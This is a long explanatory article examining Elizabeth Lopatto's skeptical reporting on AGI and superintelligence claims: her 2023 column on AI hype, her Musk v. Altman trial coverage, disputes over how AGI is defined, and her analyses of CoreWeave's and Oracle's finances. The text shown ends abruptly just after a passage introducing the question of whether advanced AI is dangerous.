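# Elizabeth Lopatto's skepticism toward AI industry claims about AGI and superintelligence

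## Who is Elizabeth Lopatto, and what did she first argue about AI hype?

Elizabeth Lopatto is a senior reporter at The Verge, an American technology news site, where she writes about technology, money and human behavior. Since March 2023 she has argued that much of what AI executives and investors say about the future serves to sell products and raise money. She objects to claims about chatbots already on sale and about machines not yet built, which the people raising money for them say will outdo humans at nearly everything. She relies mainly on an incentive argument, which holds that a claim deserves suspicion when the person making it gains if others believe it. This gives readers reason to check a claim but does not show that it is false, so the strength of her case depends heavily on her other arguments and evidence.

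### From the science desk to the money beat

Lopatto reported on science and business before she covered AI. She spent seven years at Bloomberg News covering pharmaceuticals, biotechnology and science, according to Talking Biz News, a site about business journalism. Biotech companies often raise money for years on the promise of a product they do not yet have, so covering them was probably good practice for assessing AI companies' claims. She joined The Verge in 2014 as its science editor and rose to deputy editor, running science, transportation and social media. She then "got tired of being an authority figure and went back to blogging," according to her author page at The Verge. Her new beat included cryptocurrency, business, financial technology and Elon Musk.

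Lopatto covers technology by looking at the money involved, often drawing on court proceedings and the documents that companies have to file. In the autumn of 2023 she reported from the courtroom on the fraud trial of Sam Bankman-Fried, co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. She posted updates during the trial and promised a write-up of the financial testimony. After the jury convicted him, she discussed the case on a podcast, according to The Verge's *The trial and sentencing of FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried* (2023).

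Lopatto used this method most fully in *I looked into CoreWeave and the abyss gazed back*, published in November 2025 after The Verge sent her to find out whether AI was a financial bubble. CoreWeave rents out the computing capacity, mostly chips in data centers, that AI models need. Lopatto read its quarterly reports and its S-1, the disclosure an American company files before first selling shares to the public, and took her doubts to analysts and the company's spokeswoman. For the third quarter of 2025, CoreWeave reported $1.4 billion in revenue and $369 million as the cost of that revenue, which implies a margin of about 74 percent. But the company had put most of its depreciation, the falling value of its chips and other equipment, under a different heading. When she added that $747 million to the cost of revenue, the margin dropped to about 20 percent. She looked for the same heading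 in the filings of Microsoft, Alphabet and Oracle and did not find it. She told readers her figure was an estimate, because CoreWeave said the cost of revenue already included a small part of the depreciation.

Anyone with the filings can repeat that calculation, but claims about machines smarter than people are harder to check, partly because the people making them disagree about what they are promising.

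### What AGI and superintelligence mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a disputed term for AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual or economically valuable work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every field. In January 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, described superintelligence as "dramatically more capable than even AGI." The Enlightened Spectator's *Artificial General Intelligence* quotes this phrase alongside the company's earlier definitions.

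OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ..." OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser definition, systems "generally smarter than humans." A program could count as smarter because it beats nearly everyone at written exams, yet fail the charter's test because it can't work for a week without supervision or because so much paid work is manual.

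Researchers dispute the term AGI. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell traces its popularity to researchers of the late 1990s and early 2000s who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess. In the same article, the psychologist Alison Gopnik denies that general intelligence exists in machines or in people. She argues that different problems call for different abilities, which can interfere with each other. Young children, for example, learn fast but plan badly. She calls AGI "a very good marketing slogan," which is close to Lopatto's own view.

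Google DeepMind researchers tried to make AGI measurable by grading systems on the share of people they outperform. Todd explains in *Do we already have AGI?* that on this scale an "expert" AGI reaches the 90th percentile and a superintelligence outperforms everyone. But the researchers did not specify which tasks should count, and a system's grade depends heavily on that choice. Many definitions also come from the companies selling the models, and *Pathways to AGI* (2026) warns that each company's definition becomes entangled with the features of its product.

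So informed people can look at the same systems and disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued in Nature that it has, in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* At about the same time, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said AGI could come in five years, implying that it had not yet arrived. A critic of the Nature article wanted to replace the question with "clear descriptions of what machines do" (*The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Tech Policy Press). This vagueness both helps and hinders a skeptic, because it is hard to hold an executive to a promise of AGI and also hard to show that the promise is empty.

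### The column of March 2023

Lopatto was calling AGI imaginary by 2026, but she began by asking who would pay for chatbots. ChatGPT had gained 100 million users by February 2023, faster than any application before it, according to *Ask Me Anything* (2026), a study of how the chatbot became a craze. Lopatto used the subheading "The AI hype is marketing, baby" when she challenged the excitement in *Can AI generate a way to pay for itself?* on 23 March.

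Lopatto begins by saying that she keeps hearing AI will make her obsolete as a journalist, a worker and a human being, and she wonders whether it is true. She then quotes Altman, who in 2019 predicted software "smarter and more capable than humans in every way" and, soon afterwards, a million or a billion times more capable. She replies that Altman "is highly motivated to hype AI" because he runs a startup and needs investment, rather than answering him on technical grounds. In her view, money drives technology more than code or chips do.

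Evidence supports the premise. In October 2019, Altman said that OpenAI would probably need more capital than any nonprofit had ever raised (Vanian, 2019, *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*). That summer, he had shown a reporter the contract for Microsoft's $1 billion investment, which specified that the money would help build AGI, according to the NZ Herald. But someone who sincerely expected to build AGI would also have sought billions, so the need for money doesn't show whether Altman was sincere or cynical.

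Lopatto cites self-driving cars as a precedent. In 2014 the head of Google's project said he was committed to making sure that his 11-year-old would not need a driver's license in five years. Intel forecast a market worth $800 billion in 2035, and companies disclosed $84.5 billion of investment over roughly a decade. The cars did not arrive on time. She concludes that promising a revolution tends to attract more investors than promising an improvement. That is a fair conclusion, but the example fits poorly with her claim a paragraph earlier that Google and Facebook are rich enough to fund experiments without hyping them, since the broken promise came from Google. Either rich companies hype too, in which case needing investors is only part of the explanation, or the head of Google's project simply believed what he said.

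In Lopatto's argument, venture capitalists are mostly the audience for the hype. They put about $94 billion into AI in 2021, more than double the year before. She reasons that they will eventually want a return, and that the biggest return would come from replacing people, "especially expensive, white-collar people," with cheaper machines. This connects Altman's fundraising back to her own job. She does not treat all investors as gullible, and notes that Kyle Harrison of the investment firm Contrary shares her skepticism.

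Most of the evidence on costs comes from the people Lopatto interviewed. Meredith Broussard, who teaches data journalism at New York University, says that only big or extraordinarily well-funded companies can afford to take part. Avi Goldfarb, a marketing professor at the University of Toronto, puts the cost of an OpenAI in the billions. Debarghya Das, an engineer at the software company Glean, estimates that training cost at most $4 million for Facebook's LLaMA and $27 million for Google's PaLM, not counting failed attempts and salaries. Both are large language models (LLMs), systems trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face, a company that makes machine-learning tools, adds that the spending never stops, because the models need constant testing and adjustment. Lopatto herself points out the irony that a technology expected to eliminate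 jobs needs so much human labor to get started.

Lopatto gives more of her own opinion on revenue, and she is unimpressed. She expects the money to come from dull uses such as automated customer service, which she has dealt with at the pharmacy chain CVS and finds miserable. OpenAI expected $200 million in revenue that year, and a recent share sale had valued the company at $20 billion, a hundred times as much. Goldfarb backs her doubt with an economic argument. He says that automating one task at a time makes a business slightly better at what it already does, which rarely justifies the expense, and that making billions requires rebuilding whole workflows around AI, which is riskier.

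Lopatto's boldest inference, and her weakest, is that the noise about chatbots looks like "pure marketing" because companies seemed to have stopped taking up AI. She bases this on data from the consulting firm McKinsey, which showed that business adoption of AI had leveled off by the end of 2022, after a peak in 2019. But ChatGPT was only a few weeks old at the end of 2022, so a plateau in the use of earlier kinds of AI was weak evidence about demand for it.

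Lopatto's interviewees are less skeptical than the subheading suggests. Goldfarb expects machines that diagnose as well as a 20th-percentile doctor "pretty soon," and thinks this would help patients who have a worse doctor or none. Mark Muro of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, sees finance and consulting as exposed because so much of the work is pattern recognition. Luccioni thinks wholesale replacement may never come, because mistakes in fields like trading are so costly. Lopatto leans toward Luccioni's view, citing the odd cases in which human judgment matters, but she allows that Altman's vision may pan out. She also says the boom may turn out like the dot-com one, with investors throwing money at everything. She concludes that the surest way to make money in a gold rush is to sell the shovels, which here means chips, data centers and the labor of people who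 build AI.

The column is about AI hype in general and never uses the terms "AGI" or "superintelligence." Altman's prediction of software a billion times more capable than people is plainly about superintelligence, but Lopatto treats it as an example of sales talk, calls it "grandiose-yet-nebulous" and moves on to payrolls and customer service. She does not argue that such software is impossible or far away. She says little about the danger it might pose, noting only that some people want to slow AI development because of its risks and that the financial incentive will probably "drown out any caution."

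The column has a mixed record as a business forecast. Lopatto was right that AI would be expensive, and the expense exceeded anything in the column. By the autumn of 2025, she reported, OpenAI's agreements with CoreWeave alone were worth $22.4 billion, by CoreWeave's count. She was also right that paying for it would be hard. She wrote then that OpenAI "doesn't make money," and Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, acknowledged buying huge amounts of compute "while our revenue is relatively small." The suggestion that adoption had stalled held up poorly. Her CoreWeave article cites a survey, which she does not entirely trust, in which a fifth of Americans used AI daily, although it also cites a finding that 95 percent of businesses were getting no return on their AI spending.

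The self-driving comparison also looks weaker now. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, sells driverless rides in several American cities, so the promise was kept, though late. Lopatto allows in the 2025 article that an idea can fail at first and succeed later. Pets.com failed in 2000, but Chewy, with much the same idea, sold for $3.35 billion in 2017. The advice about shovels worked for Nvidia, which makes the chips and whose rise had created seven billionaires. It looked much worse for CoreWeave, which rents the chips out. In the third quarter of 2025, CoreWeave had $51.9 million in operating income and $310 million in interest to pay, and Lopatto could not figure out how it would ever get ahead of its debt.

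## Which claims about AGI and the future has she challenged?

In 2023, Lopatto treated Altman's prediction of superhuman software as sales talk and turned to the subject of payrolls. By April 2026, she was answering such predictions directly, sometimes in a parenthetical remark and once in a whole column. Elon Musk, whose lawsuit against OpenAI reached a jury that month, often prompted these responses.

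### Musk on the witness stand

Musk co-founded OpenAI with Altman and others, left its board in 2018 and sued in 2024. In *Musk v. Altman*, he accused the company of abandoning its mission to develop AI for the benefit of humanity and pursuing profit instead. He wanted the court to remove Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and to award up to $150 billion to the company's nonprofit arm.

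Elon Musk took the stand on 28 April 2026 and forecast that AI would be as smart as any human "as soon as next year," according to a headline in The Verge's live updates. Lopatto shared the byline with her colleague Hayden Field, so the headline may not be hers. Her own report that evening, *Elon Musk appeared more petty than prepared* (Lopatto, 2026), omits the forecast but responds to the definition of AGI that Musk gave the jury, the point when a computer "becomes as smart as any human, arguably smarter than any human." She calls AGI "an imaginary thing" that many AI researchers nonetheless fear. She adds in parentheses that LLMs are not the same as intelligence and that AGI has long been "defined downward." She then drops the subject, writing, "But whatever! This case is not about that!"

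That is her whole answer, and most of the reasoning behind it is in other people's articles that she links to. She links the words "an imaginary thing" to the Scientific American article in which Alison Gopnik denies that general intelligence exists. Lopatto could mean that nobody has built AGI yet or, like Gopnik, that there is nothing coherent to build. Musk would accept the first claim, since he was predicting AGI for the following year. Only the second contradicts him, and she gives no argument for it beyond the link.

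Five months later OpenAI came close to announcing that AGI existed. At the launch of its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September, Brockman told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era." He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept." Siegler (2026) concluded in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that Brockman was treating AGI as a marketing term.

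Researchers did not agree on whether he was right. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AGI arrived with the first LLMs, because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, who helped establish AGI as a research field, thinks today's systems fall short, because a truly intelligent one would not need to take in the entire internet before it could reason. The two men mean different things by AGI. "Imaginary" is therefore a fair criticism of the idea that AGI is a single, agreed thing, but a poor reply to a witness who has just told the jury what he means by it.

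### A definition that moved both ways

Lopatto links the phrase "defined downward" to Alex Heath's December 2024 Verge article, *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI*. Heath reports Altman's guess that AGI would arrive sooner than most people think "and it will matter much less." He contrasts this with OpenAI's promise, nearly two years earlier, that AGI could "elevate humanity."

Altman's later statements support her better than the article does, because his claims about AGI changed too often for anyone to check. At the start of 2025 he was eager to say that AGI looked imminent, but by August he was saying that the term was not useful, as Goldman (2025) recounts in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*. On a podcast he suggested that AGI might already have "whooshed by," according to Windows Central. He told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it," and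 a few days later called this "a spiritual statement, not a literal one." The Verge post *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* quotes both remarks, along with his admission that AGI still needed "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs." By the summer of 2026 he was again saying that AGI was very close, as 龙 reports in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, a Chinese account of another podcast interview.

Lopatto would probably be sympathetic to Hanna and Bender's (2025) argument in *The Myth of AGI* that definitions of AGI mostly suit the economic arrangements of the people trying to build it. OpenAI had a stake in the definition while its contract with Microsoft depended on whether AGI had arrived.

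But the definition of AGI has also become more demanding. Musser recalls that after machines won at chess and Go, the field redrew the boundary to keep machines and humans apart, and notes that by some older definitions AGI arrived several years ago. Agüera y Arcas complains that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence. Musk seems to be one of them, or nearly, since he sets the high standard of a computer as smart as any human, "arguably smarter." Lopatto's phrase describes Altman well but has little to do with the testimony she was reporting.

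### Are language models intelligent?

Her remaining objection links to *Large language mistake* (2025), a Verge article by Benjamin Riley, who runs a venture on human cognition and AI. Riley argues from neuroscience that human thought does not depend on language, so a machine that models language need not think. As an example of such evidence, Musser describes how people with brain damage can lose the ability to speak or understand words and still do math, play chess and compose music. Lopatto had made a related point in a March column on the investor Marc Andreessen, writing that AI has no long-term memory and "no actual perception."

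Agüera y Arcas replies that LLMs are not built like brains. An LLM learns by predicting the next word, and to do that well across all kinds of text, it has to learn a lot about the world as well as grammar. He finds no clean separation between its linguistic and reasoning abilities. LLMs can also call on other programs where they are weak. This seems right as far as it goes, because the way people divide the work between speech and thought is weak evidence about a system that learned everything through text.

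"Not the same as intelligence" is still true despite this reply if intelligence means whatever people have. But most readers would take the remark to mean that LLMs can't do hard intellectual work, and a machine might do such work without thinking as people do. Ben Goertzel, another AGI pioneer, told Musser in September that Astra only did faster what he could do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. He meant this as a criticism, but a program that does a researcher's work faster than he can already does much of what people call intelligent. This doesn't prove Musk right, because his forecast covers everything any human can do, and it has until the end of 2027 to come true.

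### Saving humanity by building Skynet

Musk also told the jury that he had asked Larry Page, Google's co-founder, what would happen if AI wiped out all the humans. He said Page seemed untroubled and called him a "species-ist" for taking the human side. In Musk's account, OpenAI was meant to stop Google from gaining too much power over AI, which Lopatto calls "petty."

She had already mocked the founding story on 2 April, in *Elon Musk is about to be a very busy boy!* Musk and Altman, she wrote, had both been yelling about the danger of Skynet, the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films, before deciding to "save us all from Skynet by simply building it themselves." The joke points to a real oddity, but Musk testified that Google was already building such an AI, so someone less careless should compete. Lopatto attacks his sincerity without saying what is wrong with that reasoning.

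In *Elon Musk's worst enemy in court is Elon Musk*, Lopatto covers Musk's cross-examination. She reports that he first wanted 51 percent of the shares and four board seats, with three for the other founders combined. When he didn't get control, he stopped his payments to OpenAI, and while still on its board he hired away Andrej Karpathy, one of its best engineers, for Tesla. In 2018 he proposed merging the two organizations. He had written in 2016 that making OpenAI a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move," since Google's DeepMind was pulling ahead. He testified that he had read only the first box of a four-page document laying out the for-profit plan. Five hours into his testimony, Lopatto typed a note: "I have never been more sympathetic to Sam Altman in my life."

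This evidence badly damages Musk's picture of himself as a trusting donor. It is weaker evidence that he never feared AI, because someone who thought a technology might kill everyone would have an excellent reason to want control of it. These reports criticize Altman less, though *Musk vs. Altman is here, and it’s going to get messy*, a preview Lopatto wrote with Field, quotes Deven Desai, a professor of business law and ethics, on Altman and OpenAI. Desai expected the documents and testimony to make OpenAI's high-minded account of itself "harder and harder" to maintain.

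Under her own name, Lopatto wrote little else about AGI or safety in the first week of the trial. The live updates with Field included headlines about Musk's safety record, Tesla's "robot army" and a ruling that "Issues of extinction are excluded." One headline from the first day of testimony put AGI at the center of the trial, although she remarked that the case was not about AGI. She thought Musk had started badly and that the trial would be "all over but the shouting" if the defense told a clearer story. Altman and Brockman were still running OpenAI in September.

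### What normal people want

Her fullest answer to the forecasters is *Silicon Valley has forgotten what normal people want*, published on 20 April. Lopatto argues that after the financial crisis, would-be founders decided their job was to invent the future and that customers would go along. Apple's hits had worked because they met a need. The iPod, for instance, was easier to carry than a CD player and a stack of discs. She thinks companies then chased NFTs (tradable digital tokens), the metaverse and LLMs because these would make investors rich, though she admits that AI is the most useful of the three. The writer and computer scientist Cal Newport agrees in *Who Asked For This?*, where he says he noticed the same shift when it began and points to his 2015 article about the Apple Watch.

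Lopatto writes that the people who predict AI will dominate the future and take our jobs are "*hoping* that will be true." They may want to feel important or become billionaires, or they may "simply not understand other people," an explanation she considers underrated.

This argument improves on her 2023 one, which left open whether Altman believed what he was saying. Even a sincere founder can misjudge what strangers want. But her own evidence undermines it as a general account of who makes these forecasts. Eight days later she told readers that many AI researchers are afraid of AGI, and people don't usually hope for what they fear. Hoping for something also doesn't make it less likely to happen.

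She is more convincing about particular products. Altman had said he needed ChatGPT to tell him how to raise a baby. Lopatto replies that our parents managed without it, that children survive because of sanitation, vaccines and antibiotics, and that a mandatory measles vaccine would save more American children than anything OpenAI has made. She also presumes he hired a nanny. The passage is funny, but she is mostly answering a claim about survival. A parent who asks a chatbot about a rash at three in the morning wants convenience, which Lopatto herself values in her dishwasher.

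Musk has promised humanoid robot servants. Lopatto says she already has several robot servants, including her dishwasher, washing machine and dryer, and that a new one must be "at least as much bang for my buck." Anyone can apply that test once a robot has a price. Musk's record also supports her skepticism. In the 2 April article, she notes that Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, had missed its latest date, and that his plan for a highly automated car factory ended in an expensive failure, with workers assembling many of the cars in a tent. According to 龙, Altman expects robots to have their ChatGPT moment within two or three years, so his forecast is not due before 2028.

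### Users, profits and jobs

The column's broadest judgment is that LLMs are "at best, an enterprise technology" that may speed up coding or help organize data. Lopatto writes that this "has almost nothing to do with most people's lives." Yet Altman had said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, about one person in ten worldwide. That is short of "most people," but no product confined to offices has an audience that large. Lopatto also undercuts the claim by acknowledging widespread consumer adoption and saying that LLMs are supplanting Google Search, which few people would call an enterprise technology.

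Lopatto does qualify her claim, saying people use LLMs "at least as long as they remain free." A count of users can't settle whether they would stay if charged, because it doesn't separate those who already pay from those who would leave.

She was also amused that OpenAI wanted to be a consumer company, and Altman now partly agrees with her. He admitted that OpenAI had spread itself too thin over the past year and took part of the blame, 龙 reports. OpenAI now plans to concentrate on supplying AI for others to build on. But his explanation gives her view less support. He says the company branched into consumer apps and media in case revenue grew too slowly to make use of all the compute it was buying, and that revenue across the industry then grew faster than anyone expected.

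Her own reporting partly supports the word "enterprise." In *Larry's risky business*, published nine days after the column, Lopatto names Anthropic's Claude Code and Cowork as the winners of business spending on AI, while OpenAI had chased consumers. But she also reports that OpenAI had to buy extra compute at the last minute to meet demand, so people were using its products more than it had planned.

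Her doubts about AI music are harder to judge. Lopatto thinks that few people long to make songs without learning an instrument, and that AI music mainly serves scammers who collect money from streams. She supports the claim about scammers with a link to a 2024 Verge article about fake albums on Spotify, but offers only her own guess about how few people want to make songs this way.

The forecast that AI will take jobs has come true only in part. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026) reports Goldman Sachs's count of 208,000 layoffs that American companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month nationwide. Lopatto's incentive argument applies to this count too, since a company cutting staff would rather credit AI than admit to weak sales. Goldman also estimates that data centers have raised construction employment 319,000 jobs above trend.

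In 2023 Lopatto expected AI to make money from dull work such as customer service. Revelio Labs found in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that employment was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of chatbots. In the middle-income countries Revelio studied, half of the workers who left call centers found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay.

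## How does she connect the claims to money and publicity?

Companies have to pay for data centers years before they know whether their AI forecasts were right. In *Larry's risky business*, published on 29 April 2026, Lopatto traces money from OpenAI to Oracle, the database company Larry Ellison founded, which now supplies compute to AI companies. She thinks Oracle is the one publicly traded company that will show whether the AI bubble is bursting, because so much of its future depends on OpenAI, a single customer that loses money.

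### Oracle's bet on OpenAI

In September 2025, OpenAI agreed to pay Oracle $300 billion for compute. By March 2026, Oracle was reporting $553 billion in contracted future revenue, and it expected more than half of that from OpenAI. To deliver, Oracle needs five very large data centers, which together will use more electricity than all the homes in Chicago.

OpenAI could not have financed them alone because, unlike Oracle, it has no investment-grade credit rating. Lopatto writes that OpenAI is, in effect, "renting Oracle's creditworthiness." Oracle raised $43 billion of debt in fiscal 2026 at an effective interest rate of 4.9 percent, which comes to roughly $2.1 billion in interest a year. It also leases data centers that other companies build, and has promised one of those companies, Crusoe, more than $1 billion a year for 15 years. Bondholders and landlords expect their money on fixed dates,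 even if construction runs late or OpenAI can't pay.

OpenAI's ability to pay also depends on other people's money. In April, having just raised $122 billion, it expected to spend $665 billion by 2030. The other $543 billion has to come from customers, lenders and new investors. Customers alone won't cover it, since OpenAI did not expect to take in more cash than it spends until 2030. Its contracts with all suppliers came to $1.4 trillion. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm DA Davidson, told Lopatto that the new money could last a few years and made a difference for Oracle, but he was not completely sure OpenAI could reach the full sum.

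Investors will keep paying only if they expect an enormous market eventually. OpenAI's latest funding round valued it at more than $850 billion, or 28 times its projected 2026 revenue, which implies revenue of about $30 billion. Nvidia, which already makes large profits from the boom, was trading at 12 times its projected revenue. At that multiple, OpenAI would be worth about $365 billion, so more than half of its price reflects a belief that it will grow much faster than Nvidia. Investors might pay that if they expect OpenAI to do a large share of the world's paid work, but they would be unlikely to pay it for better customer service software. Lopatto does not mention AGI in the article and leaves readers to make this connection.

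By April some of the confidence was slipping. Lopatto cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had missed targets for revenue and new users, and that its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, had told colleagues she worried about paying for future compute. In late March the price of insuring Oracle's debt against default reached a record high. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Stargate, the data center venture that Altman and Ellison had announced beside Donald Trump, had hired no staff.

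### Where she gives Oracle credit

Lopatto still thinks Oracle "may be positioned to succeed." Ellison is betting that the money is in inference (running a trained model to answer requests) rather than in training new models. Oracle's databases already hold hospital records and other sensitive data. If customers can run AI on that data where it is stored, they have less reason to worry about leaks. That would also give them another reason to stay with Oracle, on top of the time and expense of moving a database. She also reports strong recent earnings and a large customer in ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Nick Patience, an analyst at the Futurum Group, told her that Ellison isn't too early this time, because Microsoft and Google have much the same vision.

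The word "early" refers to 1996, when Ellison went on *The Oprah Winfrey Show* to promote the network computer, a cheap device that would run software stored online. He had roughly described the smartphone and cloud computing, but the product flopped, and Apple and Amazon made the money a decade later. This is the best argument in the article, because it holds even if the forecasts about AI are true. Oracle has to start repaying its new bonds in 2029, so a market that arrives in 2036 would come too late to help with those payments.

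Lopatto also does not assume that success would be welcome. Ellison has told analysts that constant recording, monitored by AI, will keep citizens "on their best behavior." Lopatto fears that governments will use Oracle's databases to track people, which suggests she does not think the technology is worthless.

Oracle has done well since she wrote. Its contracted future revenue had reached $664 billion by September, and quarterly revenue from renting out computing infrastructure had grown 121 percent in a year to $7.4 billion, according to 金融界's *甲骨文(ORCL.US)AI豪赌迎来回报！* (2026). 龙 reports in *甲骨文电话会*, an account of the company's results call, that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra at Oracle's site in Abilene, Texas. Oracle also said that AI chips whose rental contracts expired that quarter were earning 20 percent more under new contracts, although most were at least four years old. That is good news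 for anyone who shares the worry in Lopatto's CoreWeave article about how fast these chips lose value. Executives have an incentive to sound optimistic on such a call, but a signed rental contract is better evidence than a forecast.

Oracle's bet has also grown. It now plans $90 billion to $95 billion of capital spending in fiscal 2027, about as much as it expects in revenue that year, though it says customer prepayments and other arrangements will keep its net cash outlay to $70 billion or less. When analysts asked about possible delays in New Mexico and Wisconsin, where Lopatto had described lawsuits and protests, co-chief executive Clay Magouyrk replied that Oracle was not relying on a single building site. Lopatto's main worry, however, was its reliance on one customer, OpenAI. If OpenAI's share is still around $300 billion, it makes up 45 percent of the new total.

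### When AGI was a contract term

AGI once had a direct financial consequence under OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. In CJR's *Q&A* (2025), an interview in the Columbia Journalism Review, the technology critic Max Read explained that OpenAI could end the relationship once its board declared that it had achieved AGI. Microsoft was also taking a cut of OpenAI's sales. So OpenAI stood to gain from a loose definition and Microsoft from a strict one, although OpenAI could hardly leave while it depended on Microsoft's computers.

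The two companies renegotiated in 2026. In one sentence of the Oracle article, Lopatto reports that the revenue sharing now ends in 2030, "rather than whenever OpenAI hits a development milestone," and that the total payments are capped. She does not say that the milestone was AGI. She attributes the repeated renegotiations to OpenAI's wish to go public, which makes sense, since investors would want to know when the payments end without having to decide what counts as AGI.

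The new date slightly weakens the incentive argument, because when Brockman spoke of "the AGI era" that September, he was no longer hastening the end of the revenue sharing. He still had other reasons to say it, since he had a company to finance.

### AGI as a substitute for a business plan

Lopatto's Oracle article deals more with contracts and debts than with the story that attracted the money. *AI Generated Business* (Merchant, 2024) covers that story at length. The technology journalist Brian Merchant wrote it for the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. The report begins with a 2019 interview with Altman. Asked how OpenAI would make money, Altman answered that "we have no idea how we may one day generate revenue." The plan was to build a generally intelligent system and then ask it how to earn investors a return. The audience laughed, and Altman said he meant it.

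Merchant argues that OpenAI used AGI to attract investors, recruit researchers, win press coverage and sell to companies. His main evidence is timing. OpenAI's April 2018 charter made AGI central to its mission, two months after the company announced Musk's departure and a search for more funders. Within a year it had set up a for-profit arm, and in July 2019 it put AGI in the headline announcing Microsoft's first $1 billion. In May 2024, soon after the actress Scarlett Johansson accused OpenAI of imitating her voice, the company announced a safety committee and a new model on its "path to AGI."

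The pattern is suggestive, but OpenAI was raising money or in trouble for much of that period, so many of its announcements would have fallen near a convenient moment anyway. Merchant also notes an exception. OpenAI did not mention AGI when it announced its $10 billion deal with Microsoft in January 2023, by far the larger of the two deals. ChatGPT was two months old and very popular, and it may have been a better pitch than AGI.

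Merchant is more persuasive about customers, to whom Lopatto pays less attention. A manager who wants to cut labor costs will be drawn to software that sounds almost all-powerful, so even a warning can help sell it. In 2023, OpenAI employees co-wrote a paper on how many jobs language models might affect. Journalists covered it as a warning, but Merchant points out that it also advertised the models' ability to replace workers.

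Some of those customers were evidently satisfied. OpenAI put its annualized revenue at $3.4 billion in June 2024, and the figures Lopatto cites for 2026 imply roughly $30 billion, about nine times as much. Sales growth on that scale gives investors a reason to believe in a large market even if they think AGI is nonsense, but they can't tell from it whether the market will be large enough to cover $1.4 trillion in contracts.

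### The investor with no inner life

In *Marc Andreessen is a philosophical zombie*, published on 19 March 2026, Lopatto applies the incentive argument to a theory of the human mind. Andreessen's venture capital firm has invested in OpenAI and xAI, Musk's AI company. He had boasted on a podcast of "zero" introspection, a remark Futrelle (2026) also criticized in *Marc Andreessen’s Dangerously Unexamined Life*. Lopatto's title refers to a thought experiment about a being that is physically identical to a person but feels nothing.

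Andreessen was drawing on *The Mind Is Flat* by Nick Chater, a behavioral scientist who argues that nothing lies hidden beneath conscious thought. Lopatto admits she hasn't read the book and is relying on a lecture and reviews. Andreessen went further than Chater's thesis as she summarizes it, telling his followers that a person is a "15 second sliding context window" whose long-term memory is mostly fake. A context window is the text an LLM can process at once. Lopatto answers that actors recite whole plays, some people with Alzheimer's disease still remember music, and personalities often stay stable for decades.

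She then suggests why the theory might appeal to Andreessen. If people have no mental depths, AI is already close to human intelligence, so it can replace them at work and his investments will make "a boatload more money." She presents this only as a possibility, and also offers a ruder explanation, that the theory felt right to him because his own mind is shallow.

Lopatto's account of Andreessen's motives is a guess, and it wouldn't count against Chater's theory even if it were correct. The investment doesn't depend on the theory either, because software that can do an accountant's job will make money however deep the accountant's mind is. Her points about memory are much stronger, since they would work equally well against someone who had never invested in an AI company.

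### Reporters who pass on the forecasts

In the ten articles in her Verge author feed from 18 March to 30 April 2026, Lopatto never criticizes reporters for repeating executives' predictions. She comes closest in her column on what normal people want, where she complains that founders are "getting high on their own supply" by listening to venture capitalists' podcasts, but that criticism is aimed at the industry, not at reporters. She also relies heavily on other reporters, since neither Oracle nor OpenAI answered her questions and many of her OpenAI figures come from The Information and The Wall Street Journal.

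Max Read makes the case against the press much more fully in his interview with CJR. He was responding to several prominent journalists who had urged readers to take AGI seriously. Ezra Klein of The New York Times had written that "person after person" from AI labs and government was telling him AGI would arrive within two or three years. His colleague Kevin Roose thought most people were underestimating what was going on.

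Read shares the common objection that AGI has no agreed definition, and adds that talk of its arrival makes readers imagine Dr. Frankenstein throwing a switch. He wants journalists to keep some distance from the industry's vocabulary. He also argues that columnists who announce that AGI is coming help AI companies raise money. While the old Microsoft contract was in force, he adds, such columns also lent credibility to a declaration of AGI that could have freed OpenAI from its partner. Read thinks LLMs may matter as much as the printing press did, and that reporters can say so without using the term AGI.

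Publishers also have financial ties to AI companies. Read says that Vox Media, then the owner of New York magazine and The Verge, licensed its articles to OpenAI and would not let him exclude one he had written for New York. If financial incentives shape what people say about AI, readers might have expected gentler coverage from Lopatto, but she calls OpenAI "a money furnace" in the Oracle article.

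A good reply to Read is that people inside AI labs see models before the public does, so a reporter who passes on what they expect may give readers a useful early warning. Some of Klein's sources, including Ben Buchanan, who had advised the Biden administration on AI, worked in government and had no model to sell. Their deadline, three years from March 2025, hasn't passed either. Read's criticism applies best to reports that leave out what the forecaster means by AGI, what he has seen and what he stands to gain.

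Insiders are most believable when their forecasts would cost them money, and Lopatto uses inside knowledge this way. Friar's reported worry about paying for compute is one of the most telling details in the Oracle article, because a chief financial officer has seen the accounts and would normally want to sound confident about them.

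## Does her argument answer the case that advanced AI is dangerous?

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, on 8 September 2026 to warn people about AI, giving up shares that would have vested two months later. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ..." and added, "This is not a marketing stunt."

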